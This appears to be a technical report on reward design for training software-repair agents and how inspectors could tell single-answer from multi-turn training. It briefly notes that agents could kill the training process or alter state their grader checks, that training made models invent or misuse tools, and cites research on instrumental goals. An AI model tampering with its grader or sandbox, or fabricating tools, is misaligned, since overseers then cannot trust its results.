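The filter discards some correct patches because, according to Together AI, an agent can stumble on one without knowing it. Suppose the model fixes the bug in its first ten steps, fails to notice, and edits unrelated files until it reaches the cap. If the tests still pass, a reward of 1 would reinforce the aimless edits as strongly as the fix. Training can collapse as these habits build up. In a comparison on the smaller Qwen3-14B, the filter prevented or delayed the collapse. Together AI also argues that rewarding only deliberate submissions encourages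 the model to test its work thoroughly, so that it can be confident when it submits.

The filter can also do harm. *SWE-Master* (2026) reports that an attempt to copy it led to steadily falling rewards and then collapse, while a different design gave stable growth and longer episodes. The paper attributes the difference to the models' starting points. Its model had already learned from many long, varied episodes, whereas DeepSWE began without such preparation and trained on easier tasks. Another possible reason is that the filter removes the penalty for running out of time, which may matter more when tasks are hard and many attempts run long.

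Compact filtering shows that the grader may not contain the whole rule for rewards. An inspector who read only DeepSWE's grader would conclude that any patch that passes the tests earns a 1, because the rule that the model must also submit the patch is in the episode loop. The comments in that loop are unreliable. According to one, the filter masks overlong episodes "if the reward is 0", but the code below it never checks the reward. The code also fails to filter episodes that end because a command hangs, although Together AI describes them as filtered.

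### What the reward achieved in 2025

DeepSWE's developers measured progress on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked problems from real software projects. According to Epoch AI, a solution succeeds if it passes the project's tests as they stood after the human developer's fix. In about 200 training steps, the share of problems that the model solved in a single attempt (pass@1) rose from 23 to 42 per cent. Each step used eight attempts at each of 64 tasks, so the improvement took only about 100,000 episodes, compared with some 5.3 million graded responses in R1-Zero's training.

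The benchmark's projects did not appear in training, so the model had not simply memorised them. But the benchmark's task format, tools and type of grader closely resemble those used in training, so the result is weaker evidence about other kinds of agent work.

Together AI's headline figure of 59 per cent came from making 16 attempts at each problem and choosing one. To choose, the developers combined a model trained to recognise correct attempts with tests that another model wrote. At least one of the 16 attempts was correct on 71 per cent of the problems, so better selection could have raised the score further. The 17-point gain from 42 to 59 per cent came from extra computation when the model was in use, so it doesn't measure what the model learned from the reward.

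Training with this reward also led the model to write less text per step and take more steps. It learned to use about 2,000 tokens on a hard step, such as working out the cause of a bug, and only 100 to 200 on scrolling through a file or running a script. R1-Zero's single-turn answers, by contrast, grew longer during training. Together AI credits part of the change in its model to compact filtering. Still, the contrast fits the idea that a model learns to find things out by acting when the reward covers a whole episode, whereas a single-answer reward can only teach it to think for longer.

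The developers also noticed that the model had begun to consider unusual inputs and look for existing tests before submitting, though no reward specifically targeted either behavior. They reported this as an anecdote and did not count how often it happened.

Some of their other experiments failed. After fine-tuning on episodes from Claude, the model did not improve in 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Two other collections of tasks gave limited gains, often because every attempt at a task failed, which left GRPO no difference in reward to learn from.

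DeepSWE was a leading open model in July 2025, but its scores are now ordinary. *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (October 2026) reports that Qwen3.5-9B solved 42.2 per cent of SWE-bench Verified before the researchers trained it. DeepSWE, which is more than three times as large, had the same single-attempt score after training.

The best agents now take on much larger jobs. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), these models helped its engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. Agents still fall short on harder tests. On the benchmark in Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (September 2026), which has ten tasks from companies' private code, Claude Fable 5.1 did best, resolving 38.8 per cent. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models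 on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group, and none met the standard the group sets for employees.

### The same reward across several harnesses

Developers still use DeepSWE's type of reward. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes an Nvidia model with 120 billion parameters, about 12 billion of which are active at a time. One stage of its reinforcement learning consists entirely of repairing repositories. In each attempt, an agent works in a container with the project's code until it produces a patch, which receives a reward of 1 if it passes the project's tests and 0 if it doesn't.

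The main change is in the tools. DeepSWE was trained with a single set, and a model trained that way may do worse when a customer's software offers different ones. Nvidia's developers kept one underlying harness, OpenHands, but made it imitate the tool formats of two popular coding products, Claude Code and Codex CLI. The finished model solved 60.5 per cent of SWE-bench problems with OpenHands' own tools, 59.2 per cent in the test labelled OpenCode and 53.7 per cent in the one labelled Codex. The reward was the same whichever tools the model used, so someone reading only the grader's code would not see that the tools varied.

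The episodes also became longer and took more compute. Nvidia's *SWE RL Case Study* (February 2026) gives a limit of 100 alternating model calls and commands in training. The settings in Nvidia's *SWE-RL (Stages 2.1–2.2)* allow 200 turns and an hour per attempt, with 32 attempts at each of 16 tasks, on 512 processors. At the time of the case study, a training step took at least 20 minutes for repository repair and about seven for other kinds of task. Nvidia therefore gave repository repair its own stage, after an earlier stage that trained single steps. Like DeepSWE's developers, Nvidia filtered out overlong episodes.

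Nvidia grades each patch in a second container, as PSRL does, but its code also contains evidence of agent training that is missing from DeepSWE's description. Nvidia's containers share the host machine's operating system kernel, so an agent that ran a command such as `killall` could shut down the training process. The harness blocks dangerous commands and returns an error message that suggests a safer alternative. Another program stops the agent's processes if they exceed a memory limit. The suggested alternatives point to agent training because a contest grader, which also has to contain faulty programs, would not need to advise a model on its next command.

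The supply of tasks has also grown. *daVinci-Env* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents 45,320 containerised environments from about 12,800 repositories, roughly ten times as many tasks as DeepSWE used.

*Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* goes further than Nvidia by changing the tools during training. It uses R2E-Gym tasks and gives a reward of 1 for a patch that passes the tests. At intervals, a second AI model reads recent episodes for recurring problems and rewrites parts of the harness. When the agent began to skip testing late in training, for example, the second model made the tool that prepares patches run the related tests automatically. The 9-billion-parameter model reached 57.6 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 47.8 per cent for ordinary GRPO with a fixed harness. Without the new tools, the trained model scored up to 7.7 points lower, depending on the benchmark.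 An inspector who read the tool definitions at the start of such a run would not know which tools the model had learned to use by the end.

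## Environment packages: where the number of turns is written

The rLLM library, which ran DeepSWE's episodes, also trains models on single mathematics answers. Prime Intellect's open-source library, verifiers, supports both kinds of training too. With either library, a developer writes an environment package containing the tasks, the grader and the rules for how the model interacts with them, and the library handles everything else.

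Prime Intellect separates the orchestrator, which runs and grades episodes, from the trainer, which updates the weights. The environment package plugs into the orchestrator, so the trainer can run the same code whether the model gave one answer or worked in a shell for an hour. Developers also use these packages to test finished models and to produce examples for other models to imitate.

### One loop for both kinds of training

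The older part of verifiers defines environments as a family of classes, in which each class inherits the code of the one above it and adds something. A class called MultiTurnEnv contains the episode loop, which works roughly like this:

```
function run_episode(task):
    state = setup_state(task)
    messages = task.prompt
    loop:
        reply = model(messages)
        add reply to messages
        if turns == max_turns or another stop condition holds:
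            break
        add env_response(messages, state) to messages
    return messages, state
```

Prime Intellect's *Environments* describes SingleTurnEnv, the class for single answers, as MultiTurnEnv with `max_turns` set to 1 and a placeholder for `env_response`. ToolEnv replaces the placeholder with code that executes the model's tool calls, and it ends the episode when the model replies without making one. Its tools, such as a calculator, keep no state between calls. StatefulToolEnv adds state that lasts for the whole episode, such as a database connection. Two more classes use that state to give the model a shell or a Python session.

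rLLM uses the same arrangement. In rLLM's *Base Environment*, the single-turn class inherits from the multi-turn class and sets the limit to 1, where the multi-turn default is 3.

Changing that number is not quite enough to turn one kind of training into the other. rLLM's single-turn class returns an empty observation after the model's reply, so raising the limit to 10 would give the model nine more turns with nothing new to read. A developer would also have to make the environment respond to the model's replies, most easily by switching to a class that has tools.

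Episodes can be long even when an environment package doesn't state a number of turns. In the January 2026 version of verifiers, Prime Intellect set the default turn limit to −1, which means no limit, for MultiTurnEnv and to 10 for ToolEnv. rLLM has a second limit in the engine that ran DeepSWE's episodes, and an episode ends at whichever limit it reaches first.

One package can also support both kinds of training. In an older guide, Prime Intellect gives an example of a loading function that returns a tool environment if its `use_calculator` argument is true and a single-turn environment otherwise. An inspector who read the whole package would still need the launch settings to know which one the developer trained on.

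### Tasksets and harnesses

The newer design fully separates the grader from the loop. It first appeared in a release of 7 May 2026, according to Prime Intellect's *Verifiers*. In July, Prime Intellect's *verifiers v1* announced that the core had been rewritten around this design and the older classes frozen. An environment now has three parts. The taskset holds the tasks, their graders and any task-specific tools. The harness is the program that drives the model, and it may be a complete coding agent or just make a single request. The runtime is where the harness runs, such as a container.

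Any taskset can run under any compatible harness. Prime Intellect's example is a taskset of addition questions with an exact-match grader, which runs under both the tool-free "null" harness and a large coding agent. The company has moved all its own environments to the new design. In one two-day run on six machines, it trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model, on repository repair in a custom harness.

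The library's other harnesses include Claude Code, Codex, a shell harness called bash and one that operates a web browser. Prime Intellect's *Harnesses* provides a skeleton for writing a new one. The skeleton installs a program, starts it with the task's prompt and sets where it sends its requests to the model. The skeleton contains no reward code, and the addition taskset contains no loop, tools or turn limit.

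Someone who sees only the reward file therefore can't tell which kind of training took place. In Prime Intellect's examples for the older design, however, the reward function and the name of the environment class are in the same file, so a reader of the grader would find `SingleTurnEnv` or `ToolEnv` a few lines further down.

Some tasksets still contain evidence of multi-turn training, because a task can have its own tools, stop conditions or simulated user. Prime Intellect's *BYO Harness*, a guide to the preview version, recommends putting a tool in the taskset if it defines what the model can do in the task. Its example is Wikispeedia, a game where players follow links from one Wikipedia article to another. The taskset includes the tools `click_link` and `go_back`, which would be good evidence of multi-turn episodes. A coding taskset may contain less evidence, since the shell usually comes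 with the harness, but an inspector would still see the container image and the tests.

The names in the configuration can be misleading. Prime Intellect's tutorial *end to end run* trains a model on a multi-turn sorting game with the null harness, so "null" means that the model has no tools, not that it has only one turn. "Agent" can mislead too, because the library uses it for any combination of harness, model and runtime. The example in Prime Intellect's *Agent* is a model with one task, "What is 2+2?"

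### One grader under two harnesses

Suppose a developer has a taskset of counting problems, such as how many prime numbers there are below 100,000. The answer is 9,592. The file with the grader might contain this:

```
# taskset.py
class CountingTask:
    prompt, answer

    reward exact_match(trace):
        if trace.last_reply == answer:
            return 1
        return 0
```

The trace is the record of the episode. For a single-answer run, the developer's configuration file could look like this:

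```
# run.toml
env.taskset.id         = "counting"
env.agent.harness.id   = "null"
env.agent.runtime.type = "subprocess"
env.agent.max_turns    = 1
```

Apart from the turn limit, these are the settings Prime Intellect shows for GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The model reasons, writes a number and receives its reward, as R1-Zero did.

The developer now decides to train the model to work in a shell for up to 100 turns, the limit in the sample code of Prime Intellect's *Own Your Intelligence*.

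| File | Line | Single-answer run | Shell run |
|---|---|---|---|
| `taskset.py` | All lines, including the grader | As above | Unchanged |
| `run.toml` | `env.taskset.id` | "counting" | Unchanged |
| `run.toml` | `env.agent.harness.id` | "null" | "bash" |
| `run.toml` | `env.agent.runtime.type` | "subprocess" | "docker" |
| `run.toml` | `env.agent.max_turns` | 1 | 100 |

In the second run, the model can write a program that counts primes, run it, read the error message, correct the program and then report the result. If the answer is right, GRPO reinforces every command the model issued. The developer changed three lines, all in the configuration file. One only puts the shell in a container for safety, so the other two change single-answer verification into a whole-trajectory outcome reward. The graders in the two runs are identical.

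The location of the turn limit has also changed between versions. In the older classes, it is an argument in the environment's Python code. The preview version allowed it in an individual task's data or in the harness settings, and the guide's text-reversal example has `max_turns: 1` beside the prompt and the answer. In the current version, Prime Intellect puts it in the agent's settings in the run configuration, separate from the taskset and the harness. Instructions telling inspectors which file to check would have gone out of date twice in 2026.

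In the preview version, explicit settings for the run overrode the task's limit, which overrode the harness's default. An inspector who found a limit of 1 in the task data would therefore have had to check that the run's settings didn't override it. In the current version, the same taskset can appear several times in one configuration with different settings, so a single run could train on the counting problems both ways.

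### What a grader's inputs reveal

A grader can use different amounts of information about an episode, and what it uses is some evidence of what the episode was like.

| What the grader reads | Example | What an inspector can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Only the final reply | Exact match with a reference answer | Nothing about the number of turns |
| The message history or the number of turns | A higher reward for finishing in fewer steps | The developer probably expected several turns |
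| A handle to a container or database | Tests that run where the model's tools ran | The model could probably change what the grader checks |

In the older classes, a reward function receives the inputs that it names. These can include the prompt, the reference answer, the model's messages and the state, which holds everything the library has recorded about the episode. The list of inputs alone is weak evidence of whether an episode has more than one turn. In one of Prime Intellect's examples, a function measures how similar a response is to the reference and saves the result in the state. A second function gives a reward if the saved number exceeds 0.8. Both functions would work on a single answer, even though they take the state as an input.

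In v1 the list of inputs is even less useful, because the graders in Prime Intellect's *Tasksets* all receive the whole trace. The addition grader can access every message and tool call but uses only the last reply, so an inspector has to read the function body to see what a grader uses.

A reward that depends on the number of turns is much better evidence. The older guide includes one that gives (10 − n)/10 for an episode of n steps, so an episode of three steps earns 0.7 and one of eight earns 0.2. In single-answer training, every attempt would get the same amount, so the reward would not affect the advantages and a developer would have no reason to include it. However, the inspector should check that the count affects the reward, because MultiTurnEnv automatically records the number of turns as a statistic with no weight, and SingleTurnEnv inherits from that class.

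A handle is an identifier that lets code reach a particular container or database session. In a stateful tool environment, `setup_state` creates the session before the model's first turn and saves its handle. When the model calls a tool, the library adds the handle to the call without showing it to the model. If the grader uses the same handle, it checks state that the model's actions could have changed.

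Contest graders also use sandboxes, so an inspector should check when the code created the session and whether any tool used it. This evidence may be missing if the grader uses a fresh container, as in PSRL's recipe. The verifiers library can run tasks in Harbor, a common format for agent tasks, and Prime Intellect lets these tasks specify a separate container for their tests.

rLLM's single-turn class passes its reward function even less, only the task and the model's latest action. That looks like a sign of single-answer training, but a developer could write a multi-turn class that calls the same function. rLLM's multi-turn loop asks for a reward after every turn, so the function might then score each action in a long episode separately.

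### The same settings in other frameworks

AgentFly, another library for training agents, also sets the turn limit separately from the grader. Its *Training Config Reference (Hydra)* lists separate settings for the name of the reward function, the tools and the maximum number of turns, so a developer could lengthen the episodes without changing the grader.

AgentFly has another setting, `train_on_last_turn`, that complicates using loss masks as evidence. When it is on, the update covers only the model's last turn, which can make training on long episodes more stable. The mask for a 50-turn episode would then contain one block of model-written tokens, like the mask for a single answer. Such training is hard to classify because the reward depends on everything the model did but directly reinforces only the final response.

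Prime Intellect's *Training* describes echo, an optional algorithm in the company's trainer that adds a second training signal for predicting the text the environment returns. Training on tool output is therefore not always a mistake, and a run that doesn't mask tool output may still have used tools. The code still has to distinguish the model's text from the environment's because it trains on the two differently.

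OpenEnv, an open framework from Meta and Hugging Face, models its interface on Gym, an older standard for reinforcement learning that rLLM's base class also follows. A Gym environment's `reset` function returns the first observation, and its `step` function takes an action and returns the next observation, a reward and a flag for whether the episode is over. In a single-answer task, the environment sets the flag after the first action.

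This interface helps an inspector more than a v1 taskset does, because one function returns both the reward and the reply to the model. Someone who found where the code returns the reward would probably also see what the model could read next. But the developer can convert one format to another. By July 2026, verifiers had early support for tasks from both OpenEnv and NeMo Gym, Nvidia's library of training environments. So an inspector would need to know which software ran the episodes as well as which framework the task came from.

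### Limits and actual turns

A turn limit is only a maximum. In the shell run above, a model that knew the number of primes below 100,000 could answer in one of its hundred turns. Records of the run are better evidence of how many turns a model took than the configuration is. Prime Intellect's trainer logs the mean number of turns for each environment. Since a completed episode has at least one turn, a mean of exactly 1 would indicate that every completed episode was a single answer.

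The trainer also saves the full configuration at each launch, with the defaults filled in, and keeps the earlier versions when a developer resumes a run. The saved configuration would show which limit took precedence. However, Prime Intellect's hosted service does not currently save this file with the trained weights, and customers have to request it from the company.

The trace is the most detailed record. In v1, the harness sends its model requests through an intermediate server, which records them even if an inspector can't read the harness's code. The new format stores each message once, whereas the older one repeated the earlier conversation at every turn. For 100 turns of 1,000 tokens each, the older format would store about 5 million tokens and the new one about 100,000.

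Even so, an inspector who counts turns per training example instead of per episode could get the wrong answer. When a long episode fills the model's context, some harnesses replace the conversation with a summary. The verifiers library then treats each stretch between summaries as a separate training example, so a 90-turn episode with two evenly spaced summaries would become three examples of about 30 turns each. Work that a harness hands to a second copy of the model also becomes a separate example, which may have only one turn.

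*OpenForgeRL* (2026) divides episodes further, describing a trajectory as an unordered collection of pairs, each with the prompt that the harness assembled and the model's response. It gives a reward for success or failure at the end. Each pair alone would look like a single-answer example, so an inspector would need to know which pairs came from the same episode to recognise agent training. In *ModHarness-RL* (2026), the programs that assemble the prompts also change as the model trains, so a copy of the harness from one day may not show how another day's prompts were assembled.

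### Environments on the public hub

*Own Your Intelligence* reports more than 2,500 community environments on Prime Intellect's hub but does not separate single-turn from multi-turn ones, and no published count seems to do so. Authors can tag a package as "single-turn", but the tag is optional, so a count based on tags would miss untagged packages.

Prime Intellect lists 23 tasksets for agents as part of its collection, with about 198,000 software engineering tasks, 137,600 search tasks and 28,600 terminal tasks. The user chooses the harness for them with a command-line option.

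A count of multi-turn environments would also be less informative than it was under the older design. Older packages usually named a class, and an inspector could sort them by that name. A v1 taskset without its own tools or simulated user has no fixed number of turns, because the number depends on the harness and the limit that a developer chooses for each run.

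## Repository repair without an episode, and what carries over to agents

DeepSWE learned to repair software by working in a container for many turns. Other developers have trained models on the same kind of bug report using only one response to each prompt. They divide the job into steps, such as choosing which files to change and then writing the change, and an ordinary program runs the steps in a fixed order. This is called agentless training, after Agentless, a 2024 program that fixed bugs this way. The task looks like typical agent work, but the training has no multi-turn episodes, and it has produced some of the best evidence on whether single-answer training makes a model a better agent.

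Four recipes from 2025 show that developers can choose how to grade a model separately from whether it works in episodes. *SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025) trained a model at Meta to write a patch in one response and rewarded the patch for resembling one written by a human developer. The model in *Kimi-Dev* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, also wrote its patch in one response, but its reward came from tests. DeepSWE worked in episodes and was also rewarded based on tests. The model in *CWM* (Meta's FAIR CodeGen Team, 2025) worked in episodes too, but its grader used resemblance when the tests failed.

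| | Tests determine the reward | Similarity to the true patch determines the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Single response | Kimi-Dev | SWE-RL |
| Episode | DeepSWE; CWM when the tests pass | CWM when the tests fail |

Someone who reads the grader can tell which column a recipe belongs in, but a rule against agent training would depend on the row.

### Resemblance to the real fix

Running tests for real software is expensive, and many projects on GitHub don't come with a working environment. Wei and colleagues avoided both problems by never executing the model's code. They gathered 24 million pull requests (proposed changes) that projects had accepted, filtered them to about 11 million, and selected ones that fixed a reported bug. Each prompt contained the bug report and the full text of the files the developer had changed, plus some related files the developer hadn't changed. Without those extra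 files, the model learned to edit every file in the prompt.

The grader comes to a few lines:

```
function grade_swe_rl(response, true_patch):
    if response has the wrong format:
        return -1
    return similarity(patch from response, true_patch)
```

The similarity function, from Python's standard library, finds the stretches of text two strings share and returns 2M/T, where M is the number of matching characters and T is the combined length of the strings. If the true patch has 200 characters and the model reproduces all but one, the score is 2 × 199 / 399, or about 0.997, even when the missing character turns "<=" into "<" and leaves the bug in place. A correct fix that takes a different approach could score much lower. Wei and colleagues acknowledge this second problem, which may keep the model from exploring other solutions that work equally well.

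They also tried a stricter rule, which gave 1 for an exact match and 0 for any other well-formed patch. The average reward was still about zero at the end of training, because there are many ways to write a real fix and the model almost never reproduced the developer's. That left GRPO with few differences in reward to learn from. Both rules penalized bad formatting, which probably explains why the two versions produced well-formed patches about equally often, but the version trained on graded similarity was better at repairing bugs.

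Training ran for 1,600 steps. Each step used 16 responses to each of 32 problems, as in R1-Zero's training, which made about 820,000 responses in all. The finished 70-billion-parameter model solved 41.0 per cent of SWE-bench Verified, using a fixed workflow that wrote 500 patches for each bug and used tests to choose one. With a single attempt and the right files already in the prompt, it solved 34.8 per cent. Llama 3.3, the model it started from, solved 5.4 per cent under the same conditions, but that comparison overstates what the reward added, because only 12.2 per cent of Llama's answers had the right format. A fairer measure is the model's five-point lead over a version trained to imitate examples built from the same pull requests, which solved 29.6 per cent.

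Wei and colleagues wrote that the fixed workflow prevented their model from learning through interaction, and planned to add episodes. CWM, which Meta released seven months later, had them. It gets up to 128 turns in a container, with a shell and small tools for editing a file, creating one and submitting the result. Its grader keeps the similarity measure as a second test:

```
function grade_cwm(patch, hidden_tests, true_patch):
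    if patch passes hidden_tests:
        return 1
    if similarity(patch, true_patch) > 0.5:
        return 0
    return -1
```

The fallback matters most on hard bugs. Suppose four attempts all fail the tests. With a reward of 1 or 0, all four would score 0 and the model would learn nothing. If two of the patches closely resemble the true fix, CWM's grader gives those two 0 and the others −1. The mean is −0.5, so if the attempts are equally long, the first two have an advantage of +0.5 and the others −0.5. (CWM's version of GRPO weights the mean by length and doesn't divide by the standard deviation.) The team says the fallback encourages the model to find the right place in the code. Meta first used the similarity measure to score single responses, but this is still a whole-trajectory outcome reward because the comparison happens after the episode.

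CWM's training also combined both kinds of reward in one run. At first, 40 per cent of the tasks were repository repair, 40 per cent contest programming and 20 per cent mathematics. Half of the contest problems called for a single answer, and in the other half the model could write and run its own tests first. The mathematics problems did not yet allow tools. About 40 per cent of the tasks were therefore single-answer problems and 60 per cent were episodes, and all of them updated the same weights. A rule for classifying whole training runs would need a threshold for cases like this.

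### Tests and containers, but one response

Kimi-Dev's training is easier than SWE-RL's to mistake for agent training, because Moonshot's developers did run tests in containers. Their system could run more than 10,000 containers at once.

The model learned two roles. As BugFixer it writes a patch, and as TestWriter it writes a test that reproduces the reported bug. Each role has two steps, choosing the files and then editing them. The model was already good at choosing files before reinforcement learning, so Yang, Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning only to train the editing step. The prompt contained the bug report and the full text of files that an earlier version of the model had chosen. The model reasoned at length, wrote its edits and stopped.

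BugFixer earned a reward of 1 if its patch passed all the tests for that bug, and 0 otherwise. TestWriter earned 1 if its test failed on the faulty code and passed on the code with the developers' fix, and 0 otherwise. Neither format nor intermediate steps earned any reward. BugFixer's grader is therefore almost the same as DeepSWE's, but the model never received the test results, just as R1-Zero didn't when it trained on contest problems.

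When the finished model is in use, a program calls it many times. For each bug the program collects 40 patches and 40 tests, and discards any test that doesn't fail on the faulty code. It then runs every patch against every remaining test and scores each patch by

S = (failing tests that the patch fixes / all failing tests) + (passing tests that still pass / all passing tests).

The patch with the highest score becomes the answer. This workflow solved 60.4 per cent of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 48.0 per cent when the program collected only one patch and one test. The model never chooses what to do next. DeepSWE, an agent, did about as well, at 59 per cent with 16 attempts per problem, but the strongest agents of 2025 did much better. Yang, Wang and colleagues list single-attempt scores of 74.9 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 69.6 per cent for Qwen3-Coder, an open model. A policy that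 permitted fixed workflows and forbade agents would therefore have ruled out the best of these results, though part of the gap may come from differences between the models.

### From workflow to agent

Moonshot's developers then turned Kimi-Dev into an agent without reinforcement learning on episodes. They fine-tuned it to imitate 5,016 recorded sessions of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet repairing software with a harness called SWE-Agent. Given one attempt of up to 100 turns, the resulting agent solved 48.6 per cent of the benchmark. That is well below 60.4 per cent, but about the same as the workflow's score with one patch and one test. It is also above DeepSWE's 42.2 per cent, but Kimi-Dev is more than twice as large, so the comparison is less informative.

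To find out how much the agentless training had helped, Yang, Wang and colleagues compared four versions of the model:

- the base model, Qwen2.5-72B, which had only learned to predict text
- the same model after mid-training, a further round of text prediction on about 150 billion tokens, mostly about software changes
- the mid-trained model after it had learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning in the two roles
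- the final model, after reinforcement learning.

The developers fine-tuned each version on between 100 and 5,016 of the Claude sessions and tested it as an agent. The final model matched the base model's best score after 100 sessions, or about 8.4 million tokens (2²³). The base model had needed all 5,016 sessions, or about 403 million tokens (1.5 × 2²⁸), which is 48 times as many. The developers concluded that agentless training gives a model "skill priors", abilities such as finding and fixing a fault, which later make it quicker to train as an agent.

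The 48-fold saving comes from the whole recipe, and reinforcement learning may account for little of it. Once each version was trained on 200 sessions, the mid-trained model performed about as well as the final one. The version that had imitated R1 also performed much like the final model at most amounts of data. Its score did drop sharply at 200 sessions, perhaps because it had memorised a narrow set of examples, but that single drop is weak evidence that reinforcement learning made the difference.

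Kimi-Dev's mid-training also included about 10 billion tokens of simulated agent sessions, in which a model opened files, searched a project and made edits one action at a time. The developers weighted these sessions fourfold, so they made up about 40 billion of the 150 billion tokens. That is roughly 100 times as much agent text as in the 5,016 Claude sessions. The simulated sessions had no shell and ran no code, so they were probably less useful than real ones. Still, the 48-fold figure covers only the Claude sessions and leaves out most of the agent data that Kimi-Dev learned from.

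Before any of the versions had been trained on the Claude sessions, the final model did worse as an agent than its predecessor, which had been trained to imitate R1. Yang, Wang and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning had fitted it too closely to the workflow's input and output format. The result may therefore reflect format more than ability. CWM's mid-training included 3 million agent sessions, but its fine-tuned version resolved almost no bugs until the team added sessions in its new harness's format. The team collected these from the model's own successes in three rounds of reinforcement learning, and the fine-tuned model's score rose to 43 per cent. A regulator who tested a model only in an unfamiliar harness could therefore badly underestimate how close it was to being a useful agent.

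Kimi-Dev's agentless training improved the agents later built from the model, mostly by making them better at writing a fix, which is the skill the single-response reward had trained. After fine-tuning each version of the model on all 5,016 sessions, the developers used another model to find the point in each test session when the agent had finished its first fix but not yet tested it. Over three runs of the 500 problems, the agent built from the base model had 484 correct fixes at that point, and the one built from the final model had 605. By the end of the sessions, these totals had risen by 94 and 113. The agentless training therefore added 140 correct fixes, 121 of which were in place before the agent had tested anything.

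The agent built from the final model also kept benefiting from extra turns beyond 70, while the one built from the base model levelled off at around 50. The developers think the habit of rechecking reasoning in a long answer may carry over to long sessions.

### Agentless training for an existing agent

*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of reinforcement learning more cleanly. It tests an Nvidia model with 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active at a time, immediately before and after 40 to 50 steps of agentless reinforcement learning. Most of the bugs had no environment for running tests, so another language model provided the reward by judging the quality of each patch.

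| How the model worked | Measure on SWE-bench Verified | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed workflow (Agentless Mini) | Average over four attempts | 41.9% | 44.3% |
| Fixed workflow (Agentless Mini) | At least one success in four | 55.2% | 57.4% |
| Agent (OpenHands) | Average over four attempts | 49.8% | 50.8% |
| Agent (OpenHands) | At least one success in four | 64.2% | 65.0% |

The developers take this as a sign that practice at code repair helps a model whichever harness it works in. The agent's result is consistent with that, but its average rose by only one point, or five problems out of 500. The table gives no margin of error, so differences of a point or less are hard to interpret. The finished model, which had also gone through reinforcement learning on real episodes, scored 50.2 per cent in the paper's main results.

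The model had also been trained as an agent before this stage, since its earlier fine-tuning included 125,000 samples of agents working on software, along with 389,000 agentless samples. The experiment therefore tests whether agentless reinforcement learning can improve an existing agent, not whether it could create one.

A preliminary study in the same paper found a similar effect in fine-tuning. A model trained on agent samples alone solved 48.9 per cent of the problems as an agent, and one trained on both agent and agentless samples solved 49.9 per cent. The share of problems solved at least once in four attempts rose more, from 62.8 to 65.2 per cent. Agentless data seems to help an agent a little, but it doesn't replace training on episodes. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a model of similar size, scored 69.2 per cent, and Yang, Liu and colleagues wrote that their own model needed stronger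 agent training, among other things.

### Tool use after mathematics training

Writing a patch in one response is similar to what a coding agent does, so some carry-over to agents is unsurprising. Mathematics is a harder test of carry-over because the training doesn't involve tools.

*Magistral* (2025) describes how the French company Mistral AI trained its Mistral Medium 3 model by reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming answers alone. The model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 26.8 to 73.6 per cent, but its score on the company's internal test of function calling, which measures whether a model calls tools correctly, barely changed, going from 87.2 to 87.4. The starting score was already high, so the test may not have left much room for improvement, and calling a function correctly is a small part of working as an agent.

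Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Trap*, did find a change. They wrote requests that a model could meet only with a particular tool, such as asking for the current time in a named village, and withheld that tool. In one test the model had no tools, and in the other it had only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The right response was to admit that it could not help. The researchers counted how often the model instead invented a tool or misused the one it had.

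Training a model with GRPO on the GSM8K school mathematics problems, without tools, made its tool use worse. As the reward for correct answers improved its mathematics, the model invented and misused tools more often in both tests.

Yin and colleagues traced the effect to reasoning, though their experiment used tool training rather than mathematics. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on tool tasks in two ways that differed only in whether the model had to reason before it acted. In the test with no tools, the original model made up a tool in 34.8 per cent of cases, compared with 41.4 per cent after training without reasoning and 90.2 per cent after training with it. The model trained with reasoning also became better at real tool use, and its score on a multi-turn benchmark rose from 13.6 to 23.5 per cent.

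Mistral's result and this one are compatible because Mistral tested whether a model makes the right call, while Yin and colleagues tested whether it refrains from making a wrong one. Neither result suggests that answer-only training produces a competent agent, but Yin and colleagues' result does suggest that it can make a model more inclined to act, which an inspector would not learn from a function-calling score.

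Even training with one tool may not improve a model's use of others. *rStar2-Agent* (2025) describes a 14-billion-parameter model that learned to solve mathematics problems by writing and running code. Although the training used only mathematics, the model's accuracy on hard science questions rose from 42.1 to 60.9 per cent. It did not improve on BFCL, a general benchmark for calling tools. An inspector would correctly classify this as multi-turn tool training, but would be wrong to assume that the model had become better with tools in general.

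There is less evidence about goal-directed behaviour, which is closer to what worries Cohen and colleagues. In *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer and Instrumental Goals*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) asked whether models trained by reinforcement learning are more likely to pursue instrumental goals, which are intermediate aims that a system adopts to reach its assigned goal and that may come to override it. They asked about reinforcement learning in general and didn't separate rewards for single answers from rewards for whole episodes. None of the agentless studies ran a direct test, which would train some copies of a model on single responses and others on whole episodes, using the same repository tasks, and then compare how they behaved as agents.

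### What training on episodes adds

Two studies of multi-turn training without tools reach different conclusions. *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (2025) changes ordinary single-answer training only by giving the model another turn, with a message such as "Let's try again", when it gets a problem wrong. This raised multi-turn accuracy by up to 14 per cent without harming single-turn performance. *Multi-turn Training with Basic Human Feedback Helps Little on LLM Reasoning* (2025) used similar feedback on GSM8K and found that models trained on single turns already performed well over several.

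In both studies, a model with five turns has five chances to be right, so it could improve its score by guessing again without learning anything from the feedback. "Try again" contains almost no information, unlike a compiler error or a failed test. For both reasons, these studies are weak evidence about agents.

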